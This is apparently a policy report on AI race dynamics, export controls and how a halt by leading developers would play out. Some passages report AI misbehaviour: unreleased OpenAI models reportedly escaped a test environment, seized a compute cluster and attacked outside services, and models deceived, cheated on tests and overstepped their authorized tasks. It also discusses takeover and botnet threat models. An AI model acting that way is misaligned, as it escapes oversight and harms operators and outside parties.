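Smuggling may have doubled the stock of advanced chips in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up there. That would be about 1.3 million H100e at the 890 H100e per megawatt assumed for OpenAI, or fewer if many of the chips are older models. Chinese companies had bought about a million H100e through official channels by the end of 2025.

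The public evidence for this estimate is suggestive but indirect. China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Much of that difference arises because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan counts them by where it ships them. The category also includes ordinary servers. Prices are better evidence, because servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. They also point out a gap in the law that lets Chinese companies build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

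Chinese production is a smaller weakness in supplier control for now, because Huawei's output is still very small compared with Nvidia's. But refusing to supply buyers increases demand for alternatives. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China after official exports of Nvidia's H20 chip paused in 2025. A supplier that uses its power against a whole country gives that country a strong reason to replace it, although replacing ASML or TSMC would take many years.

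Buyers can also keep using the chips they already have after a supplier stops selling to them. In guidance from May 2026, BIS told legitimate data center operators that they could continue to use and service their advanced chips, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026). Even if all sales worldwide had stopped at the end of 2025, the compute in operation would still have grown by about a quarter as buyers installed chips they had already bought.

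More efficient training weakens any fixed limit on compute. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, then a year from now, matching Kimi K3 will take 500 to 1,000 H100s running for three months, which is close to the threshold in the new rule. After two years, it will take 80 to 170. BIS could lower the threshold, but it would then have to check many more harmless customers. Limits on compute will remain more useful at the frontier, where developers need as many chips as they can get, than for preventing others from reaching a level the leaders passed long ago.

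### How quickly could each layer act?

The table gives rough judgements of how long a developer could carry on as before if one layer withdrew its supply.

| Layer | Time until the developer feels it | Governments with most authority |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | hours to days | United States, and the country where the data center is |
| Chip designers | several months | United States; China for Huawei |
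| Memory and packaging | several months to more than a year | South Korea, Taiwan and the United States |
| Lithography | years | the Netherlands and the United States |

Only a cloud provider can take away chips that a developer is already using. Companies further up the supply chain can only stop the developer from getting more, though they may act quickly. By early December, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Chosun Biz report cited by Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Supermicro had reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. These steps will slow the growth of data centers in the region without shutting down any that are running.

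Stockpiles, such as Huawei's reserve of foreign memory, lengthen the delay before controls further up the supply chain take effect. If ASML stopped deliveries, chip factories could keep producing at about the same rate with the machines they have, as long as somebody serviced them. A ban on new lithography machines could therefore affect chip production in the 2030s but would be almost useless in an emergency.

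The United States has by far the most authority over these layers. All five of the largest hyperscalers and most of the leading chip designers are American, and 55% of the hyperscalers' worldwide data center capacity is in the United States, according to CIO Dive. American law also reaches foreign factories, because under the foreign direct product rule a chip made abroad with American technology can require an American license. The November rule relies on this power to make foreign chip factories and packaging companies check more carefully whom they are working for.

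Competition law is much less useful at this end of the chain. Akimitsu points out that merger review can influence cloud companies but cannot create a second maker of lithography machines or reach a refinery in another country. Governments have to use export controls or pay for new capacity instead.

China also controls an important layer of the supply chain, producing about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. That gives the gallium market a concentration index of 9,804. China began to require export licenses for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024. In November 2026, its commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if Washington went ahead with the new controls on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China's control over gallium would weaken if it restricted exports for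 long. One study that Akimitsu cites found that existing ore-processing streams could yield five times the current production, but companies would first have to build the equipment to recover it.

The American export controls were designed to slow foreign competitors, so they provide little evidence about how suppliers could restrain the leading developers. Export rules do not apply to an American company that trains a model in the United States. To restrain OpenAI or Google through their suppliers, the United States would have to rely on other laws and accept losses for some of its largest companies. Other governments have fewer options. The Netherlands, for example, could stop ASML from exporting its machines, but American developers would keep the chips they already have.

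## Does having few frontier developers make them easier to correct?

Having few frontier developers makes them easier to monitor and to bring into one agreement, but it gives them little reason to slow down while they compete. Their joint commitments since 2024 have covered safety policies, testing and audits. None of these commitments limits how fast they develop more capable models, and the leading Chinese developers have joined almost none of them.

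### Why small numbers should help

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups provide collective goods more readily than large ones. A collective good is one that everybody in the group enjoys, whether or not they helped pay for it. A lower risk of an AI disaster is an example, since each developer gains from its rivals' caution as well as its own. If n equal members share a benefit B, one of them will pay the whole cost C alone only if

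B / n > C

Suppose a safety measure would cost one developer $1 billion and save the industry $4 billion in expected losses, split equally among developers. With three developers, each would save $1.33 billion, so any of them would pay for the measure even if the others did nothing. With ten, each would save only $0.4 billion, so none would pay for it alone. Members of a small group also notice more quickly when one of them stops contributing.

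Monitoring is also easier with fewer developers. Belfield says each of these companies can manage a frontier training run only once or twice a year, so a regulator could review every run in advance. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposed closer supervision, in which outside evaluators get ongoing access like an employee's and check training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026. Similarly, government supervisors already work inside some banks. Three developers would need three teams of evaluators and have three pairs of rivals who must trust each other, while eleven developers would need eleven teams and have 55 pairs.

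Olson's argument has two weaknesses here. First, it includes only the benefit to developers, but most victims of a disaster would be other people, so even a single developer would spend too little on safety. Second, Olson thought companies in a market behave differently from other groups. If they limit output to raise prices, one company that stays out can take their customers, so almost all of them need to join. A slowdown has the same problem, so even with only three developers, one refusal can be enough to prevent an agreement.

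### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first and wins. That AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

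Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team stops competing when these are equal:

s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ / e

With e = 1 and a lead of 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe. When μ = 2, the average chance of disaster over all possible leads is 42%.

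The table shows the model's results for more teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 33% | 60% | 80% |
| only its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% | 82% |
| everybody's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% | 82% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

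Knowing about rivals' progress also tends to increase the danger. The teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Public rankings put today's developers nearer the bottom row of the table than the top one, although some of their progress is hidden in unreleased models.

The chance of disaster depends on the enmity between teams as well as their number. Halving the enmity between two teams that know everything reduces the chance from 42% to 23%. Five such teams with half the enmity have a 45% chance, about the same as two completely hostile teams.

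The model assumes a single race in which the winner takes everything and nobody can make a binding agreement. Real developers have swapped the lead every few months and can punish a rival later for breaking a promise. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that competition drives risk-taking. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, and those who fell behind were drawn to the unsafe option. Behavior in a game is weak evidence about companies, but the result suggests that a regulator should watch the developers in fourth or fifth place as closely as the leader.

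### A common rule matters more than the number

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) qualifies these results with a later model, in which developers divide their computing power between research on more capable AI and serving customers. The race runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, but a developer that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize.

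With n developers, each accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total risk by at least

n × r + κ × (n − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is how much a head start improves the odds of winning (0.075 per month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.6 with two developers and 0.5 with three). If a rule sets the same pace for every developer, nobody can get ahead, and the required reduction is just r.

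| Developers | Reduction in risk needed for a month's delay | Length of the race (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| two, racing | 5.0% | 27.7 | 53% |
| three, racing | 8.3% | 18 | 75% |
| four, racing | 10.6% | 14.6 | 81% |
| three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 69 | 6% |

In this model, going from four developers to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points. A common rule for three developers lowers it by 69 points and would work equally well for any number. Having fewer developers therefore helps somewhat by itself, and could help much more by making a common rule easier to reach.

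The percentages are only illustrations. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three developers would race at the assumed speed. If the starting risk is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4%. The number of developers also matters less if each one adds a fixed amount of danger. In that case, each may race less hard as others join, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

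The two models appear to conflict on openness. Gan finds that if every developer published its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because nobody could get ahead. Gan also cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams learn how far ahead their rivals are but cannot use those rivals' discoveries, and they have no agreement to protect. Secrecy may therefore be safer when developers are racing without an agreement, but developers that have agreed to slow down need to know that nobody is cheating. Embedded evaluators could check for cheating without passing one company's secrets to another.

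Competition may also improve safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy a rival's safety practices because job candidates and customers prefer them. This is plausible for measures that require little sacrifice, though the evidence is one chief executive's experience of recruiting. It is less plausible for a slowdown, because a company that slows down loses its lead, and Amodei asks for legislation to bring a slowdown about.

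### Political power

Olson's logic also applies to lobbying, since a few companies can organize against a rule more easily than a thousand can. Frontier developers are also very rich. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

Governments may protect such companies as national champions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the Trump administration and other critics of regulation already warn about losing ground to competitors. The paper adds that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

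Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting a handful of companies regulate themselves, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. Slowing down could protect Anthropic's lead, whatever the company's motives.

There are good reasons to doubt that these companies are too powerful to correct. Officials know who they are, and a government can quickly change its approach to a few visible companies. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that President Trump took office promising to free AI from government constraints, but 15 months later the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. The companies also disagree about regulation, and an industry with three leaders cannot easily present a united front if one of them is asking for limits on how fast AI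 is developed.

### Competition law

An agreement among rivals to slow down AI development resembles a cartel's agreement to restrict output. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Such an agreement looks more suspicious when the companies are few and hold much of the market, so concentration makes private coordination easier to arrange but harder to defend in court.

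This became a practical problem in September 2026. Within days of the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responding favorably to Amodei's proposal, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). Such a pact could have harmed paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026). The complaint relies on public statements, including Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. These statements show that the companies favored slowing down, which is weaker than evidence that they agreed to do it.

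AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360 (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption could also cover agreements to fix prices or keep out newcomers.

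The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most safety work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate on whether existing law is already enough to distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel. According to Gan, the Department of Justice weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying joint ventures and standards instead of banning them outright. On that basis, sharing tests and incident reports should be fairly safe legally, but agreeing to limit the pace of development would be much riskier. A law requiring each company to slow down would avoid this problem because the companies would be following a government requirement rather than a private agreement.

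### What have developers agreed to?

| Initiative | Who took part | Who was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, since 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later Amazon and Meta | xAI and Chinese developers, as of early 2025 |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Z.ai and MiniMax | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral; xAI for one chapter | Meta, Chinese developers |
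| White House Accord, 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | Chinese developers |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the closest of these to Olson's small group. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This cooperation is useful, but each member gives up little by taking part.

The Seoul commitments promised more. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in May 2024, and four joined later. They promised to publish safety policies by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. METR's December 2025 list of companies with such policies does not include eight of the signatories, among them all three Chinese ones (Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI). The promise not to develop or deploy a model is much harder to check than the promise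 to publish a policy, because each company chooses its own thresholds and can revise them.

Anthropic's experience shows how weak such a promise can be. From 2023, its safety policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped the unilateral commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused while others went ahead. The same problem arises in theoretical models of AI races, and Anthropic faced it even with only a few rivals.

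The European code of practice has more force because it helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to obey the law in Europe. The first list of signatories, which the European Commission published in August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, included the five largest American developers. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it calls for internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and oversight by independent board members. The signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Gan notes that it has no penalties and does not limit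 speed, so in the model it would not slow the race. Moonshot did not take part, although Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026) reports that its Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July.

These agreements are some evidence that having few developers helps. Six competitors signed one document barely two weeks after Amodei's essay, which would have been difficult with sixty. But they agreed most easily on measures that leave their competitive positions unchanged. Individual companies have delayed their own models, but no group of them has publicly adopted a shared limit on the pace of development.

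Britain hopes for an agreement among governments instead. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and protection against misuse. None explicitly limits how fast AI is developed. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law.

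The compact was still a proposal in early December. Burnham had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to Altman, but the announcement mentions no talks with a Chinese developer. If China's government joined and enforced the compact, it could bring in Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek together, which no agreement among companies has done. As a small start, Amodei notes, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

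## Would correcting only the leading developers be enough?

Correcting only the leading developers would gain time, but probably no more than a year. Given how far other developers lagged in August 2026, a halt by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have kept the frontier from advancing for about four to six months. A halt by every American developer might have gained nine months to a year, because Chinese developers learn from American models. A year is long enough to fix many known security weaknesses, but it is disputed whether that is enough time to make far more capable AI safe.

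### The argument and its critics

The argument that the leaders are enough has five premises:

1. The danger begins when somebody reaches a certain level of capability.
2. The leading developers will reach that level first.
3. Governments, suppliers or the developers themselves can stop all of the leaders before then.
4. Nobody else will reach the level before the leaders have used the time gained.
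5. That time is long enough to make the danger manageable.

Few people defend all five without conditions. Belfield comes closest by proposing that governance focus on the five to ten biggest companies in the world, not just those in the United States. But Belfield would also bar countries without certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips.

Amodei starts with companies in democratic countries and lists coordination with authoritarian governments as a further step. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but opposes stopping development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

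The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rejects the fourth premise, arguing that any actor that builds superintelligence would threaten everybody. Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, mainly disputes the fifth in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". The AI Futures Project proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

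Anthropic has described a pause that, in Fudan University's account, would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop together and verify that the others had stopped. IFP, an American think tank, says the United States could probably enforce rules on its own companies today through the threat of legal action, but doing so alone might put them at a disadvantage against Chinese companies.

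### Best shots and weakest links

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the underlying problem in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). Collective goods differ in how they depend on each member's contribution, x:

- **Sum:** x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- **Weakest link:** the smallest x
- **Best shot:** the largest x

Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link is a low-lying island where each resident builds part of the sea wall. The lowest part determines whether the island floods. His example of a best shot is a city with several missile-defense batteries firing at one incoming missile. A single hit saves the city, so only the best battery matters.

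The capability frontier is a best shot, because it depends only on the most capable developer. Safety at a dangerous level of capability is closer to a weakest link, because one careless developer can cause a disaster. But a careless developer matters only if it can build the dangerous model:

safety at time t = the lowest sᵢ among developers with cᵢ(t) ≥ C

Here sᵢ is how careful developer i is, cᵢ(t) is its capability at time t, and C is the level at which the danger begins. At first only the leaders can reach C, so making them careful is enough. As followers catch up, the group that can reach C grows and eventually includes developers that nobody has corrected. So people who would correct only the leaders disagree with people who want a global treaty mainly about how fast this group grows and how much must happen before it does.

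Safety research can also depend on the single best effort. If one leading developer finds a reliable way to control very capable models and publishes it, every other developer can use it. The benefit could last much longer than that developer's lead, provided the less careful developers are willing to adopt the method.

### How much time would a halt gain?

Suppose a set of developers S stops improving its models and everyone else continues at the frontier's old pace. The delay is the lag of the best developer outside the set:

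D(S) = the smallest Lᵢ among developers outside S

Lᵢ is developer i's lag in months. The table uses the lags from August 2026, the latest date with comparable scores for all of these developers.

| Who stops | First to catch up | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | less than 1 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Moonshot | 4.4 |
| all American developers | Moonshot | 4.4 |
| all American and Chinese developers | Mistral | 16.3 |

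OpenAI's best model was 0.8 points below Anthropic's on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about three weeks of progress at the frontier's pace. A halt by Anthropic alone would therefore have gained almost no time. A halt by both Anthropic and OpenAI would have gained 4.4 months in August, but less than one month in November, after Google had caught up.

In this model, no time is gained if Meta, SpaceXAI and the other American developers stop along with the top three, because Moonshot was ahead of them. If Moonshot stopped as well, the gain would be only half a month, because Alibaba was 4.9 months behind. The gain is large only if all the leading Chinese developers stop too.

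Mistral's 16.3-month lag could be much too low or too high as an estimate of the time needed to catch up. The lag grew by almost 13 months between July 2024 and April 2026, so Mistral made only about eight months of frontier progress in 21 months. At that pace, it would need about three and a half years to reach the leader's current level. But a company in a third country could start from the published weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored 5.2 points below the leader. Even at Mistral's pace, it would close that gap in about 11 months.

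An American–Chinese halt would therefore last longer if it also limited other countries' access to chips. This is feasible because the two countries control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier systems, but the halt would then have to cover cloud providers as well as developers.

### Would followers slow down or speed up?

The table's figures hold if followers move at the frontier's old pace. A follower moving at a fraction v of that pace needs L / v months to close a lag of L months.

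Chinese developers would probably slow down if every American developer stopped, because much of their progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the American lead in capability is about four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up after an American halt. If a six-month lead takes a year to close, v is about one half. At half pace, Moonshot would need 8.8 months to catch up instead of 4.4. The one-year estimate is a judgement rather than a measurement, but scaling01's forward-looking estimate of nine to eleven months is similar.

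Slower Chinese progress would also make it more important to include every American developer. Meta was 5.9 months behind in August, and it has far more compute than Moonshot. If only the top three stopped and Moonshot slowed to half pace, Meta would catch up first, after about six months. Including Meta and SpaceXAI in the halt would then delay the first catch-up by nearly three more months.

Talent and money could have the opposite effect. Epoch AI notes that researchers move in both directions between developers with a lot of compute and those with little, for example from OpenAI to Mistral. Researchers who want to work on the most capable models might leave a company that had stopped building them. Chips can move too. Anthropic rents many of its chips under short-term contracts, and a rival can rent them when the contracts end.

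If new staff and extra chips made Moonshot 50% faster, its pace would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 of the frontier's, and the delay would fall from 8.8 months to 5.9. This movement of staff and chips is probably a bigger problem for a halt by one or two companies than for a national one. An engineer can move from Anthropic to Meta without leaving California, whereas most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there, according to Epoch AI. American export rules also limit how many of the idle chips Chinese companies could rent. A halt of several years could weaken both barriers.

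A follower could eliminate its lag by stealing the leader's model weights. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of the research institute RAND's five security levels, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The AI Futures Project still considers American companies far from secure against a determined government. It argues that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead than racing would, which is plausible if the extra time goes into security.

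### Which dangers could the leaders prevent?

Some dangers appear first in the most capable AI systems. The clearest example is losing control of a system that is helping to build its successor. According to IFP, in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

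For a danger like this, correcting the leaders is enough as long as they stay ahead. OpenAI's own models caused the July incident before outsiders could use them, so watching users or followers would not have prevented it. But followers will eventually build models that are just as capable. By then, either the leaders must have found a way to control such models and persuaded the followers to use it, or somebody must have stopped the followers as well.

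Other dangers arise once a model reaches a fixed level of capability, regardless of who developed it. A model that can help design a pathogen is just as dangerous when better models exist elsewhere, unless those models have been used to improve defenses. The table assumes that all eleven developers within a year of the frontier in August eventually reach a dangerous level, and that each has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster.

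| Who stops for good | Developers left | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 11 | 69% |
| Anthropic | 10 | 65% |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 8 | 57% |
| all six American developers | 5 | 41% |
| all eleven | 0 | 0%, until another developer arrives |

The 10% is only an illustration, but removing the three most capable developers would lower the eventual risk only a little, because eight others would remain. The remaining risk would be higher if those eight were less careful than the leaders, and much higher if one of them released its weights. This pattern has already appeared in hacking. Within about four months, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 matched Claude Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attacks. Stopping the leaders before Mythos Preview would have delayed that capability, but someone would still have had to address the risk from Z.ai.

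Dangers that depend on wide deployment, such as sudden job losses or emotional dependence on chatbots, work more like Hirshleifer's sum. The harm depends on how many people and companies use AI, including models well behind the frontier. A halt to development would not remove the models already deployed, and it could increase their use. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal for a pause would require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025, so such a rule could double the compute available to its customers.

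A limit on deployment would have to cover the largest suppliers, which may not be the most capable developers. Chinese models handled most of the traffic on OpenRouter in July 2026. Withdrawing every American model would have removed at most a third of that traffic, and less if customers had switched to other models. For consumer chatbots, correcting OpenAI alone might help a lot, because it has around a billion users.

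### What could the leaders do with the time?

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the behavior that worries researchers now. Current models can deceive, cheat on tests and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study this behavior directly. That is a good reason to expect a year gained now to be more useful than one gained in 2023, but it doesn't prove that a year is enough.

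The AI Futures Project proposes reserving some of the leaders' compute for safety. One option is to require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for other work. Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. If a company used this share to improve its models, its competitors could then copy what it discovered. But researchers may avoid testing their most advanced methods if they have to publish them. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting the safety share at about 5% and raising it once the rules work.

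IFP would also shift people and compute toward wider use of existing AI and toward protecting society, such as through better cybersecurity and defenses against disease. This approach suits dangers that arise once AI reaches a certain capability, because better defenses still help after followers reach it too. IFP opposes rules that systematically disadvantage careful companies and countries, and it recommends tighter chip controls to extend the American lead.

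In the AI Futures Project's example, an American slowdown alone would still leave a very large risk of an irreversible AI takeover. The example covers the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and the risk is 75%. American regulation lowers the risk to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group calls these figures highly uncertain, but even if they are far too high, they explain why it sees an American slowdown as a first step.

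In this example, a slowdown would also require stricter regulation. The AI Futures Project converts the 40% into a limit of about 1% a month for each of three companies, which adds up to 40% in about 17 months. If the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months, the same limit would add up to about 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly limit of just under 0.6% per company.

The two sides also disagree about what to do when the time runs out. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume, but as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Amodei would only slow down. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate but agrees with Amodei that the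 American lead leaves room for reasonable ones. So all three accept that an American slowdown is worthwhile. It is much harder to predict whether China would join, though a slowdown at home would at least make an American offer more credible.

### What have single-company delays shown?

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Its main reasons were to better protect the model's weights and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend, according to a passage from Amodei's essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No safety incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress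 by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of the delay, although he thinks the AI Futures Project's model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can still run experiments, improve existing models and prepare the postponed training run, so starting that run later does not necessarily delay later models by the same amount.

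A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs. According to a separate comment, Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work, which would be a real sacrifice. Outsiders cannot yet tell which explanation is right. But if Anthropic uses the time to protect its weights, the delay could be worth more than two or three days, because the leader's models would be harder to steal.

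Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period, during which it will not use a new frontier model to develop later ones. Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days. The table shows the median delays in two analyses.

| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
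| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

The first two columns of results are Lifland's, and the last is from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement only weakly confirms the results. Lifland assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even the 90-day rule would gain much less time than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

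OpenAI delayed a release rather than a training run. In September 2026, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited only a month or two longer for a new flagship. In the meantime, Google caught up with the leaders.

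The two cases show that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay for safety, even when it has close rivals. They also fit the simple model, in which a halt by one company hardly affects the frontier. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails, though supporting guardrails does not amount to joining the delay.

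Neither case can show how well a joint halt would work. Rivals kept developing their models, and followers could still learn from the leaders' existing ones, so nobody could observe whether Moonshot or Alibaba would slow down without the leaders' models to learn from. The delays were also too short to give many researchers or investors a reason to leave. Both companies chose to wait, whereas a joint halt would also have to restrain a company that wanted to continue. The two-to-three-day estimate is for one postponed training run at a company that continued its other research, so multiplying it by the number of leading developers would not give the effect of stopping all their research at once.
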